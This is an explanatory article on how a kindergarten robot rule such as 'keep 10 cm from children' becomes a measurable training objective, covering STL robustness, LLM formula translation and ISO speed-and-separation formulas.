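# How a safety rule such as "keep 10 cm from children" becomes a training objective for robots

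## The kindergarten rule and the terms needed to follow it

A robot safety rule states what a robot may and may not do around people and property. "Keep 10 cm from children" is a rule any nursery teacher could apply. Programmers can code such a rule directly into a conventional robot, but many current robots learn their behaviour from examples or practice, and the learning procedure works on numbers. Somebody therefore has to turn the rule into a quantity that a computer can calculate, and then decide how training should use it.

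The 10 cm figure comes from *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, March 2026), a short paper that proposes a five-step method for carrying safety requirements into a robot's training data. Its example is a humanoid robot that carries objects and puts them on tables in a kindergarten. The rule is that any object the robot puts on a table must be "at least 10 cm away from the table edge". Children run, lean and grab, and a child who bumps the table can knock down a can that stands near the edge. The 10 cm margin is meant to prevent this. TheVERSION in the paper's conclusion could easily be read as a distance between the robot and the children, because it describes the aim as turning abstract rules, such as a 10 cm buffer zone in a kindergarten, into "computable, trainable objectives".

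### A can on a table, in five steps

The method begins with a list of assets, meaning everything worth protecting. The list is not filtered or ranked at this stage, so that nobody drops an item before thinking about it. The kindergarten list contains the children, the teachers, the staff, the robot, the tables and floors, and the institution's reputation and regulatory compliance.

Exposure modes are the next term. They are the ways in which an asset could become open to harm, whatever the cause. For the task "place a can on the table", Odinokov and Yavorskiy name a falling object, a liquid spill and a collision with a child who suddenly reaches out. Hazard scenarios describe the causes. In the paper's example, the robot sets the can down 2 cm from the edge, a child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls. The paper gives no such scenario for the spill or the collision.

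In the fourth step, engineers build a three-dimensional software model of the classroom, including the geometry of the tables and their edges, and generate many versions of the scene with different table sizes, can weights and lighting. Each scene is labeled "safe placement" if the can stands more than 10 cm from the edge and "edge violation" if it stands less than 10 cm away. A can at exactly 10 cm obeys the written rule but gets neither label, so a formal version of the rule has to cover that case. Nobody has to measure the distance by hand, because the software sets the can's position.

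In the last step, engineers fine-tune an existing model on these scenes, which means they continue its training with this new data. The model learns to detect table edges reliably, and the system overrides the task planner, which decides where the can should go, whenever a placement would break the rule. The override could be an ordinary if-then check on the edges the model detects, and the example doesn't require the robot to learn a different way of placing objects.

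The paper contrasts this with training only for "successful placement", and independent evidence now suggests that the contrast matters. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained robot-control models on 97 simulated tasks, each of which offered both a safe way to finish and a direct but unsafe one. With a plain instruction, the models completed about 34% of runs, and about 71% of the completed runs broke the task's safety condition. On the tasks about the state of the scene afterwards, where the checks include an object's distance from the edge of its surface, the models completed 35% of runs but only about 6% safely. Luo and colleagues picked scenes with a hazard in the way, so these figures do not estimate how often a robot would err in an ordinary room, but they make it hard to believe that a robot that learns to place objects successfully will also place them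 safely.

Odinokov and Yavorskiy published the kindergarten method as a design and report no trained model, dataset or measurement for it. They also give no reason for choosing 10 cm over 5 or 20.

A first, small test followed in June. In *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) placed a can on a table in Webots, a robot simulator, made five videos with safe and unsafe positions, and trained a model to classify individual frames. Its precision was 0.99, meaning that nearly all the frames it classified as unsafe were unsafe. Its recall was 0.69, meaning that it classified about three in ten unsafe frames as safe. They welcome the high precision because false alarms reduce an operator's trust. For a planner override in a kindergarten, weak recall seems to me worse than weak precision, since the override never fires when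 the model misses an edge.

Five videos are also very few, since frames from one video look much alike. The text requires only a "sufficient distance" from the edge, so the experiment does not test the 10 cm rule. Dorofeev and colleagues call the work ongoing. Their remarks also count against any fixed distance, because they say a rule about table edges has to fit the particular table, the friction of its surface and the habits of the household, including whether children or pets live there.

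### When the thing to avoid can walk

The phrase "buffer zone" first brings to mind a rule that the robot itself must keep at least 10 cm from any child. This is the harder companion case, and it addresses a child who suddenly reaches out, an exposure that Odinokov and Yavorskiy listed but did not develop.

Because a table edge doesn't move, the robot can mostly follow the table-edge rule by measuring the edge's position once, just before letting go of the can. To keep its distance from a child, the robot has to find the child, who may be behind a chair or among other children, and then keep tracking them, because the distance may change while the robot is still computing its next movement. A child can also walk up to a robot that is standing still and come within 10 cm of it. The rule doesn't specify whether this counts as a violation, so the people training the robot have to decide.

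In August, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) turned to moving people in *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, which follows the rule "yield to pedestrian" through three descriptions of a street. In the traffic-rule layer, the pedestrian is a vulnerable road user with priority. In the path-planning layer, the rule becomes a sideways clearance of at least 0.5 m and a requirement to stop before the crosswalk if the pedestrian is within 2 seconds of arriving. The rule now includes a time as well as a distance because the person is moving. The control layer then turns the planned path into steering, braking and acceleration that the vehicle can physically carry out. The numbers are illustrative, and a proof-of-concept implementation was still in progress when the paper was published.

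### What the training works with

In machine learning, a policy is the trained function that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Odinokov and Yavorskiy use the word in its everyday sense when they head their kindergarten rule "Policy #1". A planner works at a higher level than a machine-learning policy. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a policy selects actions, while a planner selects skills, proposes intermediate goals or compares alternatives.

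Training adjusts the numerical parameters inside a model, and something has to tell the procedure which way to adjust them. When a model learns from examples, each example carries a label, the answer that the model should have given. For a picture of a can the label may be "edge violation"; for a movement it may be the motion that a human demonstrator made. A loss function measures how far the model's output lies from the label, and training changes the parameters so as to make the loss small. Gao and colleagues give a typical loss for movements, which compares each number in the predicted motion with the corresponding number in the demonstrated one:

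loss = |predicted₁ − demonstrated₁| + |predicted₂ − demonstrated₂| + …

The procedure averages this sum over all the demonstrations. No term in it refers to a child. If the demonstrators kept their distance, the policy may learn to do the same, but an error of 3 cm towards the child adds as much to the loss as one of 3 cm away from the child. A loss built on squared errors also pulls the output towards the average of the demonstrations, as Gao and colleagues explain, which is a problem when the demonstrations disagree. If half the demonstrators steer round a child on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through the child.

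In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. Each step earns a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well, and training searches for the policy with the largest total reward. A reward for delivered cans alone favours the quickest route, even if someone is standing in the way. Engineers therefore add a constraint, a condition on acceptable behaviour that they state separately from the goal. Here the goal is to deliver the can, and the constraint is to stay at least 10 cm from children on the way.

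Letting a robot learn this by trial and error among real children would be unsafe, so it practices in simulation, using software that computes how bodies move and what the robot's sensors would register. The simulator also provides exact measurements, which a classroom does not. The automatic checks in SafeStage read object positions and contacts directly from the simulator, but Luo and colleagues withhold that information from the models under test. A robot trained on exact 10 cm labels will likewise have to estimate the distance from its own sensors once it leaves the simulator.

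A vision-language model (VLM) is a large model that takes images and text and answers in text, so it could look at a photograph and report that a can is too near the edge. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a VLA only if it generates control commands directly, which excludes systems that select from a set of ready-made skills. Google DeepMind built RT-2, an early VLA, by taking a VLM trained on internet data and training it further on a mixture of internet and robot data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe that design as the standard one since. Because a VLA takes written instructions, the 10 cm rule can be included in them, but this does not guarantee that the robot's movements will follow the rule.

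### How strongly a constraint binds

Two engineers can both say they "put in" the 10 cm rule and mean very different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that uses one vocabulary for control theory and reinforcement learning, gives a scale for this difference. In the review, a constraint is a quantity c that should not rise above zero. For the child-distance rule, c can be 10 cm minus the measured distance. It is then −4 cm at a distance of 14 cm, which satisfies the rule, and +3 cm at 7 cm, which breaks it.

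At the weakest level, training only encourages the robot to satisfy the constraint. The condition loosens to c ≤ ε, where ε is some amount of overshoot, and the objective includes a penalty that is zero only when ε is zero. A robot may then come too close if doing so improves its task performance enough to outweigh the penalty. Brunke and colleagues also include in this level methods that limit the expected total of c over a whole run. Because this limit applies to an average, a robot can meet it despite a bad run if enough other runs are clean.

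At the middle level, the robot must satisfy the constraint with at least a stated probability p, written Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. The review's formula applies this probability at each time step, so a high p can still allow frequent violations. The simulated robot in SafeStage received new commands 15 times a second, or 900 times a minute. At that rate, a p of 99% allows an average of nine steps a minute inside the 10 cm limit.

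At the strongest level, c stays at or below zero at every step. Brunke and colleagues stress that such a guarantee can only come from the assumptions in the problem statement, and their own statement takes measurements of the robot's state as given and leaves perception aside. For a guarantee about children, the robot must also know where the child is, and we must assume a limit on how fast the child can move, because no robot can stay clear of a faster child who wants to touch it. Real systems often mix the levels. Limits on the motors are typically absolute, while limits on the robot's position, including the child-distance rule, may be soft.

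The planner override in the can example can be no more reliable than the edge detector that feeds it, even though it looks like the strongest level because it is supposed to block every placement under 10 cm. With a detector like the one in the June experiment, the override would be a probabilistic promise at best, and nobody has stated the probability p.

### From purpose to behaviour

Between the teacher's concern and the robot's movement there is a chain of substitutions:

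purpose → rule → measured quantity → training signal → behaviour

The purpose is that no child gets hurt. The rule puts this into a sentence containing a number, which already loses part of the purpose, because a heavy jug 12 cm from the edge of a wobbly table satisfies the rule but could still fall and hurt a child. The measured quantity is a distance that software can compute, from can to edge or from robot to child. The training signal turns that distance into a label, a loss, a reward or a constraint of one of the three strengths. Behaviour is what the robot then does in a room it did not train in. In their August paper, Odinokov and Yavorskiy hold that the safety objective stays the same while its representation changes from layer to layer. They offer no experiment to support this, and it has to be checked separately at each step between layers, since a robot can learn its training signal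 perfectly and still follow the wrong distance.

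## Turning the sentence into a measurable condition

To compute the distance in "keep 10 cm from children", software needs two points to measure between, and the rule specifies neither. On the robot's side, engineers could measure from the centre of the base, from the gripper, or from whichever part is nearest to the child. Their choice can change whether the robot complies. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from a child and holds a can that sticks out 12 cm towards her. The robot complies if engineers measure from the gripper, but the can is only 8 cm away. A can may hurt her as much as a gripper would, so held objects ought to count, and the software then needs the size and position of everything the robot picks up.

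Choosing where to measure on the child is no easier. Software that tracks people in camera images often estimates the positions of joints, such as wrists and shoulders, which lie inside the body. The skin is a few centimetres nearer to the robot, and a sleeve, a ponytail or a toy in the child's hand may be nearer still. If engineers measure only to the torso, a robot arm can pass right next to an outstretched hand without breaking the rule.

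The condition also needs a definition of "child". If the software goes by height, it might mistake a kneeling teacher for a child or a tall six-year-old for an adult. Applying the rule to everybody avoids these mistakes, but it also prevents teachers from taking a cup from the robot's gripper.

Handovers are a problem with children too, because they bring the distance down to zero on purpose. A nursery teacher would probably assume that the rule allows the robot to hand a child a cup, and would hardly want it to pull its arm away from a child falling off a chair. Parents may well disagree about whether a robot should ever comfort a crying child by touch. Programmers can write any of these cases as an exception, such as "unless a handover is in progress". The software must then detect handovers, and whenever it wrongly detects one, it switches the rule off while a child is close.

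### Who closed the gap

Even after we define the two points the distance is measured between, "keep" can mean at least three things. On the gap reading, the distance must never fall below 10 cm, no matter who moves. On the approach reading, the robot must never bring the distance below 10 cm by its own movement, although a child may. On the standstill reading, the robot must stand still whenever the distance is below 10 cm, no matter how that happened.

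The readings give different results when a child walks up to an idle robot. If she stops 5 cm away, the robot breaks the rule under the gap reading, even though it has not moved, but not under the approach or standstill readings. If it then backs away to restore the distance, it still complies with the approach reading but breaks the standstill reading by moving at all.

| What happens | Gap reading | Approach reading | Standstill reading |
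|---|---|---|---|
| A child walks up to an idle robot, which stays still | broken | kept | kept |
| A child walks up to an idle robot, which backs away | broken | kept | broken |
| The robot rolls up to a sitting child and stops at 9 cm | broken | broken | broken |

The gap reading is the strictest, since a robot that never comes within 10 cm of a child automatically satisfies the other two. It is the only one the robot can't guarantee by itself. Even a slow child can come within 10 cm if the robot has a wall behind it, or if backing away from her would bring it closer to another child. If training penalizes every gap below 10 cm, the robot may learn to stay out of any room where children are playing, because that is the only reliable way to avoid the penalty.

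The two readings that depend only on the robot's behavior also have faults. If a child's fingers are caught between the robot's arm and a table, the arm needs to move, but the standstill reading forbids it. The approach reading allows the arm to withdraw, but it also allows the arm to sweep past a child's face at a constant distance of 5 cm, because the gap doesn't shrink.

The readings also need different data. The gap reading needs only a record of distances. The standstill reading also needs the robot's speed, and for the approach reading, engineers must work out how much of each change in distance came from the robot and how much from the child. A team that has stored only distances can therefore apply only the gap reading, and may not notice that it has made this choice.

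### The safety margin

All three readings use the same measured quantity. The safety margin is

margin = (smallest distance between the robot's surface and the child's surface) − 0.10 m

where the robot's surface includes anything it is holding, and the nearest child counts if there are several. This is the constraint quantity c of Brunke and colleagues with the sign reversed, so a negative margin means that the robot and the child are too close.

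Measuring from surface to surface matters because the distance between centres can be much larger than the gap between the robot and the child. For example, the centre of the robot's base might be 50 cm from the centre of a child's torso. If the robot extends 25 cm from its centre towards the child and the child's torso extends 12 cm towards the robot, the gap is 13 cm. The child can then reach out and touch the robot without changing the distance between the centres.

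The margin also has a lower limit of −10 cm, because surfaces that touch are 0 cm apart. It is therefore −10 cm whether a robot brushes a child's sleeve or hits her at full speed. To treat the collision as worse in training, designers have to add another quantity, such as speed or contact force.

### Writing the rule in signal temporal logic

The margin describes a single moment, while the rule covers the whole time the robot is running. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. Its smallest formulas are comparisons, such as "margin ≥ 0". "Not", "and" and "or" combine them, and three further operators add time: "always" requires a condition at every moment of a stated interval, "eventually" requires it at some moment, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. For a run that lasts T time steps,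 the gap reading is

always, from 0 to T: margin ≥ 0

Papers on STL differ on whether a comparison is true when the quantity is exactly zero. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa et al., 2026) requires the quantity to be greater than zero, whereas *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) also accepts zero. The child-distance rule allows a distance of exactly 10 cm, so it needs the convention in *ReasonSTL*.

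The standstill reading becomes "at every moment, margin ≥ 0 or speed = 0". The approach reading replaces "speed = 0" with "the robot's own movement is not shortening the gap".

STL gives each run a yes or no and also a score, called robustness, which measures how clearly the run satisfies the formula or how badly it fails. Fushimi and colleagues list the rules for computing it. The score of a single comparison is the value of its quantity, here the margin. "Not" reverses the sign of a score. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest score over the interval, because the condition only has to hold once, and "always" takes the smallest, because the condition has to hold throughout. The robustness of the gap reading is therefore the smallest margin during the run.

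Suppose a robot passes a child and the software records five distances:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (cm) | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Margin (cm) | +15 | +6 | +2 | −1 | +4 |

The smallest margin is −1 cm, at step 4, so the robot broke the rule by 1 cm. If the distance at that step had been 11 cm, the score would have been +1 cm and the run would have passed.

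The score depends only on the worst moment. A robot that spends all five steps at 9 cm also scores −1 cm, although it was too close for five times as long. The score also depends on which moments the software records. A robot moving at 30 cm per second and measuring its distance 15 times per second covers 2 cm between measurements. It can be at 11 cm in one measurement and standing still at 9 cm in the next. Both measurements satisfy the formula that requires the robot to stand still within 10 cm, even though it moved inside that limit between them.

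That formula also compares a distance with a speed, because "or" takes the larger of their two scores. The condition "speed = 0" can be scored as minus the speed, which is at most zero. With a child at 9 cm, the distance score is −1, so a robot at rest scores 0 and can't score higher while the child stays there. If the robot moves at half a centimetre per second, it scores −0.5. Expressed in centimetres per minute, the same speed is 30, and the score becomes −1. Anyone who trains with such a formula therefore has to choose the units and scales deliberately.

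### What happens when training smooths the minimum

A numerical score is attractive for training because a learning procedure can ask which small change would raise it. With an exact minimum, the answer involves only one step. In the run above, moving the robot slightly further away at step 4 improves the score, while changes at step 3 or step 5 have no effect, even though step 3 is where the robot should have begun to turn. Engineers can therefore replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that depends on every step. A common one is

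smooth score = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−k × margin₁) + e^(−k × margin₂) + … )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. With margins in centimetres and k = 0.4, step 4 has about 67% of the influence on the score in this example, step 3 about 20% and step 5 about 9%. The score therefore gives training some information about the approach as well as the closest moment.

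Smoothing makes the score less accurate near zero, the boundary between keeping and breaking the rule. With k = 0.4, the run that broke the rule by 1 cm scores −2.0 cm, which is too low but has the right sign. The corrected run, in which the robot never came closer than 11 cm, scores −0.9 cm, so the smooth score wrongly marks it as a violation.

A different approximation errs the other way, by overestimating the smallest margin. It takes a weighted average of the margins, giving each the weight e^(−k × margin) so that small margins count most. The other four margins still pull the average above the smallest one. For the run that broke the rule, the average is +0.4 cm with the same k, so training would treat the run as compliant even though the robot came within 9 cm of a child.

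A larger k brings both approximations closer to the true minimum. At k = 5, each gives almost exactly −1 cm for the five-step violation. But the logarithmic version can be as much as ln(n)/k below the true minimum, where n is the number of steps. A robot that stands exactly 11 cm from a child for one minute, at 15 readings per second, produces 900 margins of +1 cm. With k = 5, its smooth score is 1 − 1.36 = −0.36 cm, which wrongly indicates a violation. Raising k further reduces this error but again concentrates the influence on the worst step, which the smoothing was meant to avoid. It is probably best to use the smooth score for training and the exact minimum for deciding whether the robot kept the rule.

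### Letting a language model write the formula

Few nursery managers can write temporal logic, and a robot may have dozens of rules, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. Ye and colleagues built STL-Bench, which pairs each of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese with an STL formula. The requirements come from six engineering fields, including robotics, and translating about 73% of them involves a calculation, such as converting 30 minutes to 1,800 seconds.

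On the English part, GPT-5.4 produced the expected formula in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 26% and DeepSeek-V4 in 31%. ReasonSTL, a much smaller model that Ye and colleagues trained to call a calculator and a unit converter, reached 51%. A version of ReasonSTL without these tools reached 81% on DeepSTL, an older collection of English sentences generated from a grammar, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.7.

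Strict scoring explains part of the poor results. The automatic check rejects a formula that uses the name "rotational_speed" if the answer key uses "rpm". When human judges reviewed 100 English cases and accepted any formula with the right meaning, the specially trained model, ReasonSTL, no longer led the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Both scored 53%, so nearly half of their formulas were still wrong.

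The answer key contains errors too, including one in a distance rule. The rule required a robot's gripper to stay within a 5 cm radius of a target, but the reference formula lets it deviate by only 0.5 cm in each of two directions, which makes the region square and a tenth of the proper width. A correct translation would therefore have been marked as an error. The same mistake in the child-distance rule would turn 10 cm into 1 cm, and the formula would still look well formed. Ye and colleagues conclude that the accuracy is too low for unsupervised use in safety-critical systems and that experts should review each formula.

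Newer models do better on linear temporal logic (LTL), an easier language whose conditions are either true or false and contain no measured quantities. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into LTL. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 91.0% of 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and carries objects, 74.0% of 1,992 sentences with more varied nesting, and 97.2% of 599 commands for a rover in a mine. GPT-6 Astra was within three percentage points on each set. These figures come from one run per model.

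The mine rover has a rule to always hold still if a person is nearby, which resembles the standstill reading. A score of 97% on such commands is encouraging, but the models could choose "person nearby" from a list of 36 ready-made conditions. Someone had already decided what distance counts as nearby and from which surface to measure it.

Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction and assembles the formula from the answers, so the formula is always grammatical. It scored 95.4% on the rover commands. They point out that it can be right only if it can build the intended formula. If it had a pattern for "hold still when a person is nearby" but none for backing away, no wording of the child-distance rule would produce a formula that requires the robot to back away from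 an approaching child.

### Right form, wrong quantity

A translator can get the logical form wrong, for example by writing "eventually" for "always". Even with the right form, it can fail at grounding, which is connecting the words to the right things in the robot's software. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) scored the two separately. To test the form alone, they replaced each phrase about the world with a placeholder, giving sentences such as "at every moment, at least one of prop_1 or prop_2 holds". The best system translated all of these correctly in three simulated settings. When it also had to match the phrases to conditions in the software, its accuracy was 54% for search and rescue, 60% for traffic lights and 46% for a warehouse. In the warehouse, for example, it had to match "long chair" to an object that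 the software listed as a bench.

Those tests used small, older models for the matching. A few months later, the same group trained a model for this step alone. It first picks an action from the robot's list and then considers only objects of the type that the action accepts. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, compared it with Lang2LTL, an earlier system:

| Correct formulas | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
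|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, form only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL, form and grounding | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, form and grounding | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

English and colleagues had trained GinSign on all three settings. When they trained it on two and tested its grounding on the third, it still chose correctly at least 94% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 51% and 87%. A kindergarten with its own furniture and vocabulary would also be a new setting. The child-distance rule depends mainly on a number, and the group leaves numbers and time bounds to future work.

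The perfect scores for form also need caution, because all the test sentences come from 43 templates. In STL-Bench, where requirements vary more, even ReasonSTL got the bare structure right in only 56% of English cases. Ye and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4 and found that 40% contained an operator the sentence didn't call for. The model had translated phrases like "surges past 75 amperes" as the instant of crossing a threshold, but the requirement covered the whole time above it. In the standstill reading, the same mistake would require the robot to stop at the instant a child crosses the 10 cm line but let it move again a moment later. ReasonSTL once placed half of a requirement outside the "always", so the formula checked that half only at the start.

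In a rule as short as "always, margin ≥ 0", a translator is more likely to misinterpret "margin" than to get the form wrong. If the robot's software offers a signal called "distance", the translator will probably use it, and an automatic check will mark the formula as correct. But the formula doesn't show whether that distance is measured from the robot's base or from the can in its gripper.

### Sentences with more than one correct formula

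Most translators return a single formula even when the sentence allows several. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which could mean that the robot must avoid A in either case or only on the way to C. An instruction in a kindergarten can be ambiguous in the same way: "Take the cup to the kitchen or put it on the shelf while keeping 10 cm from children." If the distance rule applies only to the shelf, the robot doesn't have to keep 10 cm from children on the way to the kitchen.

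Their method keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, turns each into a formula, merges the duplicates and shows the user the rest with plausibility scores. In a trial on twelve sentences, it found every interpretation they had identified by hand. When they asked ChatGPT to list all the interpretations of the five ambiguous sentences, it found 11 of 14. Two of its three wrong formulas applied the avoidance condition at the wrong point or for the wrong length of time. One of these required the robot to start avoiding A only once it had reached C.

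The method ranked the narrowest interpretation as the most plausible for four of the five ambiguous sentences, once with a probability of 99%. These plausibility scores reflect the grammar software's tendencies and don't measure safety, so a system that automatically took the top formula would drop the avoidance condition from part of the task. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user the movements that each formula would produce, which seems a better use of the list.

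The method can't distinguish the gap, approach and standstill readings, though, because the grammar of "keep 10 cm from children" is the same in all three. It also requires an explicit time expression, which the sentence lacks. Picking the strictest reading automatically wouldn't help, because that is the gap reading, which the robot can't guarantee, so someone who knows what the rule is for has to choose.

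### A hot drink at 11 cm

Suppose the engineers have chosen the gap reading, the margin includes held objects, the sensors are exact, and an expert has confirmed the formula. The robot carries a full cup of hot tea past a child. The side of the cup is the nearest surface to her, 11 cm away, so the margin is +1 cm and the robot complies. The tea can still scald her if the robot jolts or she reaches out, but the formula would give a cup of cold water at the same distance the same score.

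The distance is a measurable proxy for what the rule is meant to protect. It works reasonably well for slow collisions with the robot's body, but it omits speed, and a robot at 11 cm may be at rest or moving too fast to stop in time. It hardly works for spilled tea, because the liquid travels after it leaves the cup and the formula has no term for temperature.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety, which concerns harm to people, objects and the robot, from semantic safety, which includes instructions with a missing constraint that makes a plausible action unsafe. The example fits the second category, because the translation is accurate but the sentence itself lacked the constraint. Translation benchmarks couldn't detect this omission because they compare each formula with a reference formula for the same sentence, so even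 a model that scored 100% would reproduce it.

An engineer can add a condition that the robot must stay at least 50 cm from children whenever it is holding a hot drink. The robot then needs a way to tell hot drinks from cold ones, and someone has to justify the 50 cm. Scissors and heavy pans would need their own conditions. Because each condition covers only a danger that somebody foresaw, some researchers would rather give a general model the written rule and let it reason about the situation.

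The formula can also give the right action a low score. A robot that catches a child as she falls off a chair has touched her, so its robustness for that run is −10 cm, the same as if it had knocked her over.

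## How far away the robot must react: speed, stopping and sensing errors

A robot that starts to slow down when a child is 10 cm away will break the rule, because both keep moving until the robot has stopped. To keep the safety margin from turning negative, the robot has to react at a greater distance, which depends on how fast the two are moving, how long the robot takes to stop and how accurately it measures the gap.

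Suppose a robot arm moves towards a child at 0.5 m/s while she walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to detect her and trigger the brakes, then slows evenly to a stop over another 0.2 s. The child's speed is the walking speed in a machine-safety standard, and the other numbers are assumptions. In those 0.3 s the child covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m. The arm covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before braking and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 m while braking, when its average speed is 0.25 m/s. The gap shrinks by 0.58 m in total, so to keep 10 cm between them the robot must start to react when the child is still 0.68 m away. If it waited until she was 10 cm away, it would touch her about 0.05 s later, before the brakes came on.

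Reacting at 0.68 m satisfies the standstill reading of the rule, because the arm is at rest by the time the child comes within 10 cm. It can't satisfy the gap reading, because if she keeps walking, she crosses those 10 cm in about 0.06 s. An article in the trade magazine Control Design, *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*, describes a robot that moves back as far as a person steps forward. To do that here, the arm would have to reverse and retreat at 1.6 m/s, more than three times its original speed.

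### The separation formula

Factory engineers do the same sum when they place light curtains and other safeguards around a machine. Their standard is ISO 13855, which gives the distance a safeguard needs from the danger so that the machine has stopped before anybody reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

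S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the speed of the approaching person, set at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands and arms because people reach faster than they walk. T is the total time the system needs to respond and stop. D_DS is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it responds, and Z covers further allowances. If using 2.0 m/s gives a distance above 50 cm, engineers may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result must then be at least 50 cm.

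The machine in this formula stays where it is. A robot arm can move towards the person, so ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, adds the robot's own movement:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 0.48 m |
| S_r | distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.05 m |
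| S_s | distance the robot covers while braking | 0.05 m |
| C | how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor responds | 0 (assumed) |
| Z_d | uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0 (assumed) |
| Z_r | uncertainty in the robot's position | 0 (assumed) |

The result, S_p, is the protective separation distance. If the measured distance falls below S_p, the robot makes a controlled stop, and it may start again once the distance is larger than S_p. Engineers call this technique speed and separation monitoring. Marvel and Norcross (2016) analyse the formula's inputs and report test results for it in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. The child-distance rule adds 0.10 m to S_p, because S_p only has to prevent a moving robot from touching someone.

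The two times in the formula are easy to underestimate. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, a set of university lecture slides, points out that the reaction time includes detecting where the person is, processing that signal and activating the stop. The stopping time is extra, and it varies with the arm's pose, planned motion, speed, tool and load. An arm that stops in 0.2 s when empty may need longer when it is fully extended and holding a full jug.

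The formula has since moved into a full standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). This second edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. For approach speeds, ISO still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and a reference with a year applies only to that edition. An engineer who follows the robot standard exactly therefore uses the 2010 edition, although the 2024 edition replaced it about three months before the robot standard came out.

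According to Pilz, ISO 13855 also requires S, the distance from the safeguard to the danger, to be at least 100 mm. This equals the kindergarten's 10 cm, but the kindergarten's figure is the gap that should remain after the robot has reacted.

### One rule, many reaction distances

The 0.68 m belongs to one set of speeds and times. Changing a single assumption can halve it or push it above a metre:

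| Change to the example | Reaction distance |
|---|---|
| none | 0.68 m |
| the arm moves at 0.1 m/s and brakes equally hard | 0.34 m |
| the child reaches out at 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m |
| the robot needs 0.3 s to react instead of 0.1 s | 1.10 m |
| the child runs at 3.0 m/s (assumed) | 1.10 m |

The slow arm can react at a shorter distance mainly because it stops in 0.04 s, which leaves the child less time to walk. Its own shorter movement makes little difference, since the fast arm moved only 10 cm. An extra 0.2 s of image processing adds 42 cm to the distance at which the robot must react, because the gap closes at 2.1 m/s until the arm starts to brake.

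The distance at which the robot must react also depends on where engineers measure from. The definition in ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced by Certifico, an online publisher of safety regulations, measures from "any moving hazardous part of the robot system" to any person in the shared workspace. This resembles the surface-to-surface distance in the safety margin. In a case study that Hoffmann presents, the system measured to the robot's base and ignored the position of the arm. The formula gave 1.17 m, but the arm might have been pointing straight at the person, so the engineers had to add its full reach of 0.8 m. The robot therefore had to react at 1.97 m. In a small classroom, that distance could keep the robot stopped for most of the day.

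For training, the simplest correction is to put the stopping distance into the measured quantity:

reaction margin = measured distance − S_p − 0.10 m

At a distance of 0.50 m, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s has a reaction margin of −0.18 m, although it is still well outside the 10 cm limit. At the same distance and 0.1 m/s, the reaction margin is +0.16 m. The ordinary safety margin doesn't depend on speed, so it is +0.40 m in both cases.

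Engineers can also keep the ordinary margin and let the robot learn the right distance in simulation, where reacting too late leads to violations. This works only if the simulator reproduces the robot's delays and braking, and if the simulated children walk. If the simulated arm sees without delay and stops instantly, it can repeatedly move to 11 cm from a child without a violation, but a real arm with the same policy would hit a child who walked towards it.

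### Standards written for adults

A kindergarten can use this arithmetic, but the published numbers were meant for industrial workplaces. ISO describes the people near the robot as working adults, and its scope excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and any application to which "the public or non-working adults have access". CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* (2016) states that the older specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its safety principles may be useful elsewhere.

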